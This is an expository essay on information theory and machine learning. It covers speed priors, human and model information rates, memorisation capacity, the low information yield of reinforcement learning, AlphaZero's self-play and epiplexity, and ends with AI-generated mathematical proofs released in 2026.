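The most developed reply was that relativity may be no more complicated than Newton's theory, and perhaps simpler. Einstein's field equations fit on one line:

$$R_{\mu\nu} - \tfrac{1}{2} R\, g_{\mu\nu} + \Lambda g_{\mu\nu} = \kappa T_{\mu\nu}$$

The left side of Einstein's equation describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy in it. titotal answered that the equation becomes complicated once its terms are written out, and that a programmer simulating a falling apple would use neither theory, just a constant downward acceleration. The commenter objected that this counts the description of curved space toward relativity's length but leaves the description of flat space out of the other theory's. The disagreement is partly about the choice of programming language, since relativity could be the shorter theory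 in a language with curved geometry built in.

titotal came to accept that relativity could be called simpler for someone who already knew what Einstein knew about electromagnetism and the speed of light, though not for a machine with three pictures. The commenter declined to defend the three-frame claim at all, but did accuse titotal of confusing two priors, one based on the length of a program and one that also counts its running time.

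Solomonoff's prior uses length alone. A *speed prior* also penalises slow programs. In the version that Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, propose, a program of length $|p|$ that takes $t$ steps to produce the data gets the weight

$$\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t} = 2^{-(|p| + \log_2 t)}$$

so each doubling of the running time costs as much as one extra bit of program. Compare a 1,000-bit program that takes $2^{60}$ steps with a 1,030-bit program that takes $2^{20}$. By length alone, the first gets about a billion times the weight of the second. With running time included, their costs are 1,060 and 1,050 bits, and the second gets 1,024 times the weight of the first.

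Because the penalty is logarithmic, it is mild for theories that are merely slow to simulate. If relativity took a million times as many steps to simulate as Newton's theory, its extra penalty would be only 20 bits, so it would still be favoured if its description were 21 bits shorter. The penalty is much larger for quantum mechanics, because the known general methods for simulating it exactly on an ordinary computer take time that grows exponentially with the number of particles. The penalty in bits therefore grows in proportion to that number, and an apple has roughly $10^{25}$ atoms. A learner with a speed prior would favour some approximation that takes less computation, even if quantum mechanics is true and has a short description.

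Hutter doesn't consider this a defect, because he holds that the amount of computation a theory requires has no bearing on its standing. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged matter, is very hard to compute with, but that doesn't count against it as the theory of all chemical processes. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed a speed prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), takes the opposite view. In *The New AI* (2003), he supposes that a machine with limited resources is computing the universe, and postulates that all the outcomes no program can produce within time $t$ have a combined probability at most inversely proportional to $t$. titotal's remarks about simulated apples rest on a similar idea, that a programmer who wanted to save effort and computing power would leave relativity out.

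A computer can evaluate a speed prior, but not Solomonoff's prior. Filan and colleagues prove that their version predicts well if a computer can estimate the true probabilities in polynomial time, meaning no faster growth than some fixed power of the length of the data. If the process is also deterministic, the number of errors grows only logarithmically with that length. But computing the prior can take doubly exponential time, so nobody could run this learner on a video of an apple either.

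### A decoding contest

In 2022, users of the internet forum LessWrong tried a small version of the story's exercise. The organiser posted an unexplained binary file of 16,760 bytes and gave participants two weeks to find the process that generated it. They worked together in the comments and found it in two days.

The file held 2,095 numbers in a standard 64-bit format. The first three were 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, and a short program produced the rest. The program works through the list from the front, reading two neighbouring numbers, $x$ and $y$, at a time. If either is greater than 2 in absolute value, the program adds $x/2$ to the end of the list and moves forward one place. Otherwise it adds $xy+1$, $x-y$ and $y-x$ and moves forward two places. The fourth number is 0.65, half of 1.3, because 2.1 is greater than 2.

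Participants noticed early on that the data had a pattern every eight bytes. One read each group of eight as a number in the standard format and found that every value lay between −4 and 4.2, and that the first values had few decimal places. Others saw that many numbers were immediately followed by their negatives. The participant who solved the puzzle also noticed that some numbers were half of an earlier number, worked out the rest of the rule from there, and wrote a program that reproduced the file exactly.

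The organiser took this as evidence of the power of intelligence to unravel strange data, and it does show that people can find a compact rule without being told what the data mean. It is much weaker evidence that a machine could infer physics from a falling apple. The organiser said the puzzle was too easy, because the number format was standard and the file contained everything the system had done, whereas a scientist would have a few measurements from a much larger system. The data also had no measurement noise, and participants knew that a short answer existed and could check it bit by bit. A video of an apple, by contrast, is a small, noisy sample of the world that many theories would fit equally well.

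The script for a follow-up puzzle, *Challenge*, was about as long as the first solution but took nearly ten minutes to run. A prior based on length alone would assign the two scripts similar probabilities. But at ten minutes per guess, someone who has to run each guess in full can test only about 144 a day on one machine.

### Starting from a library

The premise titotal disputes least is that scientists use their data inefficiently. In the post, titotal accepts that an AI could have worked out the laws of physics far faster than people did, given the same information, but denies that the apple contains that information. A reasoner that extracts a hundred times as much from each relevant observation needs about a hundredth as many, but it still gains nothing from irrelevant ones. Relevant observations often require special equipment. To measure the gravitational attraction between objects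 in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

Nobody knows how much more efficient a machine could be than scientists at learning from data. Yudkowsky compares scientists with Solomonoff's learner, which no computer can run, so the gap between them doesn't show how efficient a buildable machine could be. In *That Alien Message* he says he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to using its data efficiently. Theory has sometimes come before observation. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein needed it, and Einstein was confident in general relativity before the eclipse measurements supported it. But Einstein started from Maxwell's equations and decades of experiments on light.

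No real system would have to start from three frames, as titotal also says. The people in Yudkowsky's story bring a whole civilisation's mathematics and physics to the first grid. Later they read a handful of the senders' physics papers and learn far more from the experiments than the senders had. Schmidhuber makes a related point when he says people inferred gravity from falling apples together with the movements of distant lights, because one law for both was simpler than two.

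An AI trained on the scientific literature has those lights too, along with Mercury's orbit, the eclipse photographs and Cavendish's results. It is an open question how much these records imply that nobody has yet worked out. One of titotal's commenters used astronomy as a guide to what can be inferred from limited data. Astronomers can detect a planet from a slight periodic dimming of its star and estimate what the star is made of from its spectrum, but they can't locate the planet's islands, whose positions depend on chaotic processes.

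## How many bits people and AI models take in

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the human senses gather about a billion bits per second, while a person's behaviour, from typing to playing video games, uses only about 10 bits per second. For a language model, the comparable quantities are how much text it trains on and how much information its weights retain.

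### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister calculate the rate of a behaviour from the number of different actions a person could have taken in a given time. They ignore differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English carries about 1 bit per character for a reader who can use long stretches of earlier text to guess what comes next, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Shannon's estimate was higher because it covered only short spans of text. Typists slow down sharply when copying random letters.

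People's information rates are low even in tasks where hand speed isn't the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits per second. A champion at memorising random binary digits managed 1,467 in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second, and the record for memorising a shuffled deck of cards corresponds to about 18 bits per second. People read and recognise objects faster, at roughly 30 to 50 bits per second.

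Each of the 6 million cone cells in a human eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second. The retina compresses this at least tenfold. The optic nerve's million fibres can each fire about 50 times a second, with about 2 bits per spike, so the nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a lower estimate of 10 million bits per second.

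The visual world feels more detailed than 10 bits per second would allow. Zheng and Meister say this is because people can look at any spot they are curious about and find detail there. Vision is blurry away from the centre of gaze, and dinner guests who close their eyes can describe surprisingly little of the table.

The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that he found the argument for the limit convincing for conscious tasks, but that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble would give a "vastly higher bit rate". *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) makes the compatible point that the 10 bits count only distinctions that change the outcome of a task,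 and that much of the complexity of behaviour can lie in the body and in lower-level neural control.

Someone who absorbed 10 bits every second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would take in about $3 \times 10^{10}$ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, can store at most about 50 terabytes, over ten thousand times as much.

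Experience might also shape the brain without a person noticing. Zheng and Meister discuss an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. Edges normally occur at angles across all 180 degrees, but these kittens saw a range of only about 40. If their brains learned this perfectly, they gained $\log_2(180/40) \approx 2$ bits. Such statistics take few bits because they are nearly the same everywhere in the visual field. The calculation is persuasive for simple statistics, but other things a brain might learn unnoticed, such as how to move a hand to catch a ball, could take many more bits.

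### What a speaker of English has learned

In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimated how many bits people learn when they acquire a language, which is one large part of human learning. For each kind of linguistic knowledge, they compared a learner's uncertainty before and after learning it. Their best guess for an English-speaking adult is about 12.5 million bits.

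| Kind of knowledge | Bits | How the estimate works |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 | 50 sounds at 15 bits each |
| Sound sequences of words | 400,000 | 40,000 words and idioms at 10 bits each |
| Word meanings | 12,000,000 | 40,000 meanings at 300 bits each |
| Word frequencies | 80,000 | 40,000 words at 2 bits each |
| Grammar | 697 | Structure of 111 textbook sentences |

The grammar figure comes from counting the ways to group the words of a sentence into phrases. Three words can be grouped in two ways, so identifying the right grouping takes 1 bit. Eleven words can be grouped in 16,796 ways, so identifying the right one takes 14 bits. Mollica and Piantadosi added up these bits for 111 sentences that linguists had chosen to illustrate different constructions.

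Word meanings make up 96% of the total and are the most uncertain part. The estimate treats each meaning as a small region in a 300-dimensional space and assumes that learning a word takes 1 bit per dimension. A much lower estimate assumes that children are born with all 40,000 meanings and only have to match them to words. There are 40,000! (40,000 factorial) possible matchings, so finding the correct one takes about 554,000 bits. Estimates of the total run from 0.8 million to 41 million bits.

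Spread over 18 years, the best guess comes to about 1,900 bits a day. Even the slow conscious channel, at 10 bits per second, could supply that in about three minutes. Children need far more than three minutes of speech a day, presumably because most of what they hear contains little information about the words they are still learning. The count also leaves out some of what speakers know, such as which words tend to follow which and how conversations work.

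### A child's eyes and a model's text

Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, compared how much data a language model gets from text with how much a child gets from sight. His example model was trained on 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each, or $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two optic nerves have a million fibres each and every fibre carries 10 bytes per second, the child has received about $10^{15}$ bytes, roughly fifty times as much as the model. LeCun concluded that text alone won't lead to human-level intelligence.

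The obvious objection is that most of the visual bits are redundant, since neighbouring points look alike, one moment looks like the next, and the two eyes see nearly the same scene. Using the lower estimate of 10 million bits per second for each eye reduces the ratio of the child's data to the model's from fifty to about seven. If one counts only the 10 bits per second that a person can act on, four years of waking life come to 72 megabytes, and the model has received over 200,000 times as much as the child. Text is redundant too, so a fair comparison would compress both, but there is no good estimate of how much a child's visual input would shrink.

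LeCun accepts that vision is highly redundant but considers this an advantage, because a system that learns by prediction needs regularities to predict. This is a fair reason not to simply discard the redundant bits, as Finzi and colleagues' shuffled photographs illustrate. But his argument also means that the fifty-to-one ratio doesn't measure how much a child can learn from seeing. People born blind receive no visual input and still learn to speak and reason.

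### The supply of text and the size of the memory

One of Meta's 2024 Llama 3 models has 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate counts only text good enough for training, allows for using some of it more than once, and excludes private messages, video and text written by models. Llama 3's training set was about 5% of this stock. If the trends of 2024 continue, developers will be using all of it between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they train models on unusually large amounts of text for the models' size.

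In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can retain by training small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each token was drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048 with equal probability, so it carried 11 bits. If the trained model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, recording that token takes only 1 bit, so the other 10 must be stored in the model. Adding up these savings over all the strings gives the amount the model has memorised. As the researchers added strings, this total rose and then levelled off, at about 25 million bits (3 megabytes) for a model with 6.9 million parameters.

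The models could memorise at most about 3.6 bits of data per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits held no memorised data.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the Llama 3 model could hold about 29 billion bits, or 1 bit for every 520 tokens it was trained on. This is a large extrapolation, since the biggest model in the random-string experiments had about 20 million parameters. But Morris and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on real text. These models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to store less about each passage and more about patterns that also held in new text. Once the training set was large enough, models could complete passages from it hardly more often than passages they had never seen.

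Other experiments have found different limits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier measurements as 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which followed the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels, found only about 0.8. The amount a model stores also depends on how long it is trained. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and found that they stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times, but 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

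Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that all such studies trained their models too briefly or tuned them too little. They looked for the smallest model that could learn a set of random facts perfectly, using up to 49,920 facts and repeating each one up to 40,000 times. The width the model needed (how many numbers it uses to represent each token) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

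A few weights still can't hold unlimited information. Random facts can't be compressed, so the bits needed to store them grow at least in proportion to their number, and those bits have to be somewhere in the model. Basareh and colleagues count the table of token representations separately. That table has a row for every person, place or thing in the facts and grows with the data, so it probably holds much of the information.

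By Mollica and Piantadosi's count, everything an English speaker has learned about the language would fit in a network 640 times smaller than the Llama 3 model, even if the network stored only 1 bit per parameter. Either the count leaves out most of what a speaker needs to know, or current training methods need far more parameters than the knowledge requires, or both. The count excludes facts about the world, for example, and training text is full of them.

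### One token and one attempt

Pretraining gives a model the correct next token at every position in a text. In reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward, the model may have to write thousands of tokens before its answer is marked right or wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord compares the two methods in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025).

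With a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, a token can carry about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits. A model well into pretraining can guess much of the text from its context, and Ord estimates that it gains at most about 3 bits per token.

For reinforcement learning, he assumes that a reasoning model writes over 10,000 tokens per attempt at a hard maths problem, and perhaps a million on a long software task. A pass/fail result then yields less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens on the maths problem and less than 1 bit per million on the software task. If a token takes the same computation in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, each bit takes at least 30,000 times as much computation on the maths problem as in pretraining, and at least 3 million times as much on the software task.

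Ord stresses that these are maximums, and a model may learn less from either method. He checks the figure of 3 bits per token against GPT-4, which he estimates has about a trillion parameters and about 10 trillion training tokens, and finds about 3 bits of weights per token. But this counts roughly 30 bits for each parameter. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, GPT-4 would have room for only about 0.4 bits per token, and the Llama 3 model for 0.002. Models evidently keep much less than is available in pretraining. Even so, 0.002 bits per token is about twenty times the most that a 10,000-token attempt can provide per token.

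The result of an attempt, like any yes-or-no answer, provides a full bit on average only if both outcomes are equally likely. The last column of the table lists the entropy of the result at each pass rate.

| Pass rate | Bits from a pass | Bits from a failure | Average bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

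At a pass rate of 0.1%, a pass carries about 10 bits but comes only once in a thousand attempts, so it adds 0.01 bits to the average. The failures add about 0.001 more, because each was almost certain to happen. Tasks that are too easy have the same problem, since a model that passes 99.9% of the time also gains 0.011 bits per attempt.

The information a method yields for a given amount of computation is therefore a product of two factors:

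$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{FLOP}} = \frac{\text{samples}}{\text{FLOP}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{sample}}$$

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and a sample is one token in pretraining or one attempt in reinforcement learning. Longer attempts reduce the number of samples per FLOP, and very low pass rates reduce the number of bits per sample. If each attempt uses 10,000 tokens, gaining one bit takes 10,000 tokens at a pass rate of 50% and about 880,000 at 0.1%.

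The second factor alone would make it hopeless to learn a language from scratch by trial and reward. Suppose an untrained model has to complete "The capital of France is" and considers all 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary equally likely. In pretraining, the model sees the answer, "Paris", which carries 16.6 bits. With a pass/fail reward, it guesses a token, almost always learns only that the guess was wrong, and gains 0.00018 bits on average, about 90,000 times less.

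Developers therefore use reinforcement learning on models that pretraining has already made fairly capable, and it helps to choose tasks that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Self-play keeps the difficulty right automatically, because a player wins about as often as it loses against an equal. AlphaZero learned from the result of each game and also from its search through possible moves, which gave it a target for every position.

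### Why reinforcement learning works anyway

Despite its low yield, reinforcement learning has greatly improved language models at mathematics and programming. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, offers evidence that this improvement takes few bits. LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. In the experiments, reinforcement learning worked as well with LoRA as when all the weights could change.

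Schulman's explanation is that there isn't much information to store. Ten thousand maths problems with 32 attempts each can provide at most 320,000 bits. The smallest version of LoRA adds about 3 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At 3.6 bits each, those added parameters can store over thirty times as much information as the problems provide.

Even 320,000 bits is a high estimate. Suppose a problem has one correct answer and the model's 32 attempts all give different answers. Either one attempt is right or none is, so only 33 results are possible. Together, the attempts provide at most about 5 bits about the answer rather than 32.

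Such a small number of bits can have large effects because pretraining has already taught the model most of what the task requires. Ten bits are enough to pick out the best of 1,024 ways of approaching a problem if the model can already carry out all of them, but not enough to teach it any of them from scratch. Learning the 12.5 million bits in Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate would take at least 12.5 million attempts at one bit per attempt, and over a billion at a pass rate of 0.1%.

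Some bits also matter more than others. In reinforcement learning, the result of an attempt depends on whether the model did what its developers wanted, whereas most of the bits in a web page concern its exact wording. A model that gets better at predicting the wording of a hasty comment (Ord's example) may be no better at proving theorems. Text does contain information about proving theorems, but pretraining also adjusts the same weights for many other predictions, and those adjustments are mostly noise to someone who only cares about theorems. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights only for success at the chosen task.

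This seems to me the most plausible explanation for why the method works, but it is hard to test because researchers have no agreed way to count how many of a text's bits are relevant to a given task. Reinforcement learning is also noisy. It rewards or penalizes thousands of tokens based on a single result, though most of them didn't affect that result, so developers average over many attempts.

A model can be trained to copy its successful attempts token by token, which makes each token a target, as in pretraining. Because the model wrote those tokens itself, the only information it gets from outside is that the attempt passed. An agent that runs programs or looks things up during an attempt is an exception, because what it observes is also input from the environment.

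Developers can also give a model more information by making rewards more detailed. If a program has to pass ten tests and the reward is the number it passed, there are 11 possible scores, which can carry up to 3.5 bits. Reporting each test separately allows up to 10 bits. Rewards for individual steps could provide even more, but a step that looks promising to a grader may not lead to a correct answer. Ord accepts that partial credit can help, but doubts that a model could usefully extract more than a few bits from a graded score, however precise it is.

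Ord's own explanation for the success of reinforcement learning is that the shortage of bits limits the breadth of a model's abilities more than their depth. DeepMind's game-playing programs became far better than people at the games they practised, but practising one Atari game usually made it harder for a program to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, taught models about Ming dynasty politics and fashion without anyone intending it to. In October 2025, Ord therefore expected that as developers relied more on reinforcement learning, new models would surprise people less often with abilities nobody had trained. He presented this as a hypothesis, which could be tested by comparing how much models improve on the tasks they were trained for with how much they improve on unrelated ones.

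## Gaining ability by computation, without new observations

In most reinforcement learning, the result of an attempt depends on something outside the model, such as an answer key or a person's judgement. AlphaZero had no such source, because the rules determined the result of every practice game. It still went from playing random moves to beating the best chess program of 2016, which a basic theorem of information theory seems to rule out.

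### The data processing inequality

Let $W$ be whatever a learner wants to know about, $X$ what it has observed, and $Y$ anything it computes from $X$, possibly with the help of random numbers unrelated to $W$. The *data processing inequality* states that

$$I(W;Y) \le I(W;X)$$

so computing on an observation can't increase the information it carries about something else. The proof takes two steps. Anyone who has $X$ can compute $Y$ without looking at $W$ again, so having both reveals exactly as much about $W$ as having $X$ alone. And having both reveals at least as much as having $Y$ alone, because extra knowledge never increases average uncertainty. $Y$ therefore reveals at most as much as $X$.

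Suppose someone rolls a die and reports only whether the number is 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6. The report provides 1.58 of the 2.58 bits needed to know the number. If a listener then passes on only whether the number was 5–6, the next person gets 0.92 bits. No calculation by either of them can recover the bit needed to distinguish a 5 from a 6.

Similarly, a fixed procedure can raise Kolmogorov complexity by at most about the length of the procedure. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's training algorithm are short. In principle, running the same code from the same random seed would produce the same network, so the network's shortest description is no longer than the code and the seed. Yet, as Finzi and colleagues point out, what AlphaZero learned about openings, tactics and the value of pieces takes up megabytes in its weights.

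### How AlphaZero improved its own play

AlphaZero's network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each legal move, which estimates how promising the move is, and a value between −1 and +1, which estimates how the game will end. Before playing a move, the program checks these estimates by searching ahead.

The search consists of many short simulations, 800 per move during training. Each one starts from the current position and follows a line of play, at each step choosing the move with the highest score

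$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, $P$ is the probability the network gave the move, $n$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network gave a high probability and the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the result in the averages for all the moves that led there. If the game is over, the program uses the true result instead of the network's evaluation.

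For example, suppose move A captures a queen but lets the opponent checkmate soon afterwards. The network gives A a probability of 0.6 and a quieter move B only 0.1. After 100 simulations, the search has tried A 50 times, with an average value of −0.3, and B 10 times, with an average of +0.2. With $c = 1$, A now scores about −0.18 and B about 0.29, so the next simulation tries B. If B keeps doing well, it might end up with 640 of the 800 simulations.

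The program chooses its move according to these counts and stores the position for training. It later adjusts the network so that the move probabilities shift towards the proportions from the search and the value shifts towards the actual result of the game. For B, the network had given 10%, and the target is now 80%. The network then tends to give B a higher probability without any search, so a search of 800 simulations can start from that better guess and find something further ahead in the game.

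An untrained chess network's guesses about who will win are worthless, but the rules determine the correct result of a checkmate however badly both sides have played. A search can find a checkmate one move away. Once the network recognises such positions, a search can find the moves that lead to them. In this way, the network can learn accurate values for positions further and further from the end of the game.

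This training took an enormous amount of computation. If the 44 million practice games averaged 100 moves, counting both sides, they would have required about 3.5 trillion simulations. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games. The finished network then saved computation during play. In the match against Stockfish, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million.

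### The rules already implied the best moves

A computer can solve noughts and crosses. It lists every position, marks the finished games as won, lost or drawn, and works backwards to find the best result each player can force from every earlier position. This shows that the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. The same procedure would work for chess, but chess has far too many positions for any computer to go through.

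An observer with unlimited computing power would therefore know the best moves as soon as it knew the rules. For that observer, the best move in any position has zero entropy, so practice games can't provide any information about it. The data processing inequality holds, since both sides are zero. Real players are uncertain about the best move because they lack the computation to find it, and Shannon's measures don't account for that limit.

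A *pseudorandom generator* shows how large that difference can be. It is a program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a long string that no efficient procedure can distinguish from coin flips. Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the output has a million. There are only $2^{128}$ possible outputs, so the output's entropy is at most 128 bits. An observer with unlimited computing power could look at the first few hundred bits, try every seed, and predict the rest. But a machine that tried a billion billion seeds per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. An observer with realistic resources can't predict the remaining bits any better than coin flips, so for that observer the output contains almost a million bits of unpredictability. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this result for observers whose computing time grows no faster than a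 fixed power of the length of the data.

Nobody has proved that such generators exist. Their security depends on the assumption that some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse, and such assumptions can turn out to be false. In October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that, if correct, disproves the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture from 1999 about how long certain logic problems take to solve. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that two of the people who proposed the conjecture are helping to examine the result, and that the result leaves open the larger question of whether P equals NP. The result also doesn't show that pseudorandom generators are impossible.

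### Epiplexity

A pseudorandom generator creates only noise, which would not help a chess player, but AlphaZero's computation created patterns that a network could learn and apply to positions outside its training data. Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity to measure such patterns separately from noise.

They start from the shortest description of the data that an observer with limited computing time could use. The description has two parts. The first is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible data, and the second is the record of the actual data, which is shorter when the program gave those data a high probability. If $T$ is the time limit, the best program is

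$$P^* = \underset{P \text{ runs within } T}{\arg\min}\ \Big\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big] \Big\}$$

where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits. The epiplexity of the data is $|P^*|$, the length of the best program. The average length of the second part is the *time-bounded entropy*, which is the unpredictability that remains for this observer.

In the earlier example of 10,000 yes-or-no labels, a 3,000-bit classifier left about 1,500 bits to record. If no other program within the time limit gives a shorter total, the labels have an epiplexity of 3,000 bits and a time-bounded entropy of about 1,500 bits. A million coin flips have almost no epiplexity but a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits, because the best program treats every string as equally likely. A million repetitions of "01" have very little epiplexity or time-bounded entropy.

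Changing the time limit can change both quantities. With unlimited time, a short program could predict perfect chess play by working through every continuation. A program that has to answer within a second needs knowledge about which positions are good, which makes it longer. Finzi and colleagues suspect that there is no fixed limit on how much longer the best fast program can be than the program that generated the data. They haven't proved this, but they do prove, assuming that some functions are hard to reverse, that there are data whose epiplexity grows at least with the logarithm of their length, which is only about 20 for a million bits.

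They estimate epiplexity by training neural networks, because no one can search through all programs. A network's *loss* on a token is the number of bits needed to record that token using the network's predictions, and it falls as the network learns. The simpler of their two methods takes the loss on each training token when the network first processed it, subtracts the finished network's loss on the same token, and adds up the differences. On a graph of loss against tokens, this sum is approximately the area between the curve and its final level.

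If the loss falls steadily from 10 bits per token to 4 over the first million tokens and then stays flat, the area between the curve and its final level is $\frac{1}{2} \times 6 \times 1{,}000{,}000$, or 3 million bits. Pure noise gives a flat curve, so the area is zero. Very simple data give a curve that drops almost at once, so the area is small. The area is large only when the network keeps improving for a long time.

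This simple method isn't rigorous, because it doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length exists and runs within the time limit. A stricter method, which takes 2 to 10 times as long, trains a second network on text generated by the first and counts the bits needed to specify that text to the second network as it learns. The simple method's estimates are usually several times larger, but both methods tend to rank datasets similarly. The simple method is therefore better for comparing datasets than for estimating how many bits a network has learned.

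### Three rules that take eight bits each

An *elementary cellular automaton* is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. Each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the next value for each of the eight possible combinations of those three values, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules.

Finzi and colleagues took random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule to each row for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. They compared three rules, using 100 million tokens for each.

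| Rule | What the loss did during training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fell quickly, then stopped | Low | Low |
| 30 | Did not fall | Low | High |
| 54 | Kept falling slowly | High | Medium |

Rule 15 turns each cell into the opposite of its left neighbour. If the ends of the row are joined, the result after 48 steps is the first row shifted 48 places to the right, which a model can learn quickly. Rule 30 produces output that looks random to the models. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a model can learn to recognise them and predict much of what they will do.

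The programs that produced the three data sets were nearly the same length and used the same amount of computation. Only the rule 54 data gave the models much to learn, so computation alone does not create structure.

A second experiment with rule 54 compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that wrote out the intermediate rows first. With little computing power, predicting directly worked better, and the best model's epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step model suddenly became better, probably because it had learned to apply the eight-bit rule repeatedly. Its epiplexity was much lower. The travelling patterns had been a shortcut for models without enough computing power to run the rule. A chess player's sense that a queen is worth more than a knight is probably a similar shortcut, since a player who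 could examine every continuation wouldn't need it.

### Whether the structure is useful elsewhere

In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of human chess games, written with either the moves or the final board first. Working out the board from the moves is easy, but guessing the moves from the board takes a better understanding of how games develop. The board-first models had higher loss but higher epiplexity. After further training on two new tasks, both kinds of model were equally good at finding the best move in chess puzzles, but the board-first models were clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

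Epiplexity may also help explain why training on text leads to broader abilities than training on images. At the same computing budget, text had the highest epiplexity of the data compared, followed by chess games. A collection of small images contained the most information overall, but over 99% of it was unpredictable pixel detail.

Epiplexity measures the amount of structure, whatever that structure is about, so a model trained on high-epiplexity data may still do poorly at a particular task. A model could learn a great deal about rule 54, for example, without getting better at translating French. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe the link between epiplexity and performance on new tasks as largely untested before their work. They trained a separate model on each of five kinds of text,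 including scientific papers, computer code and web pages, and compared each model's epiplexity with its average score on seven tests. The correlation was 0.88, but with only five data points, a correlation that strong would appear by chance about one time in twenty.

They also built a method that chooses training text by its expected gain in epiplexity. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, it raised the average score on ten tests from 42.2% to 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for an existing method that doesn't use epiplexity. The evidence so far supports a modest link between epiplexity and performance.

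### Mathematics without new observations

The axioms of mathematics imply its theorems, just as the rules of chess imply the best moves. Proving a theorem takes no new observation, so recent mathematical results by AI systems are a good test of how much computation can add to existing knowledge.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written by a model it had not released. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. One manuscript, which OpenAI says did not come from its standard procedure, contains a claimed proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros govern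 how prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, which is still open, states that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

About 42% of the main results (about a third, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*) came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results were at different stages of verification and that those without a Lean proof might contain errors. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a day later the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

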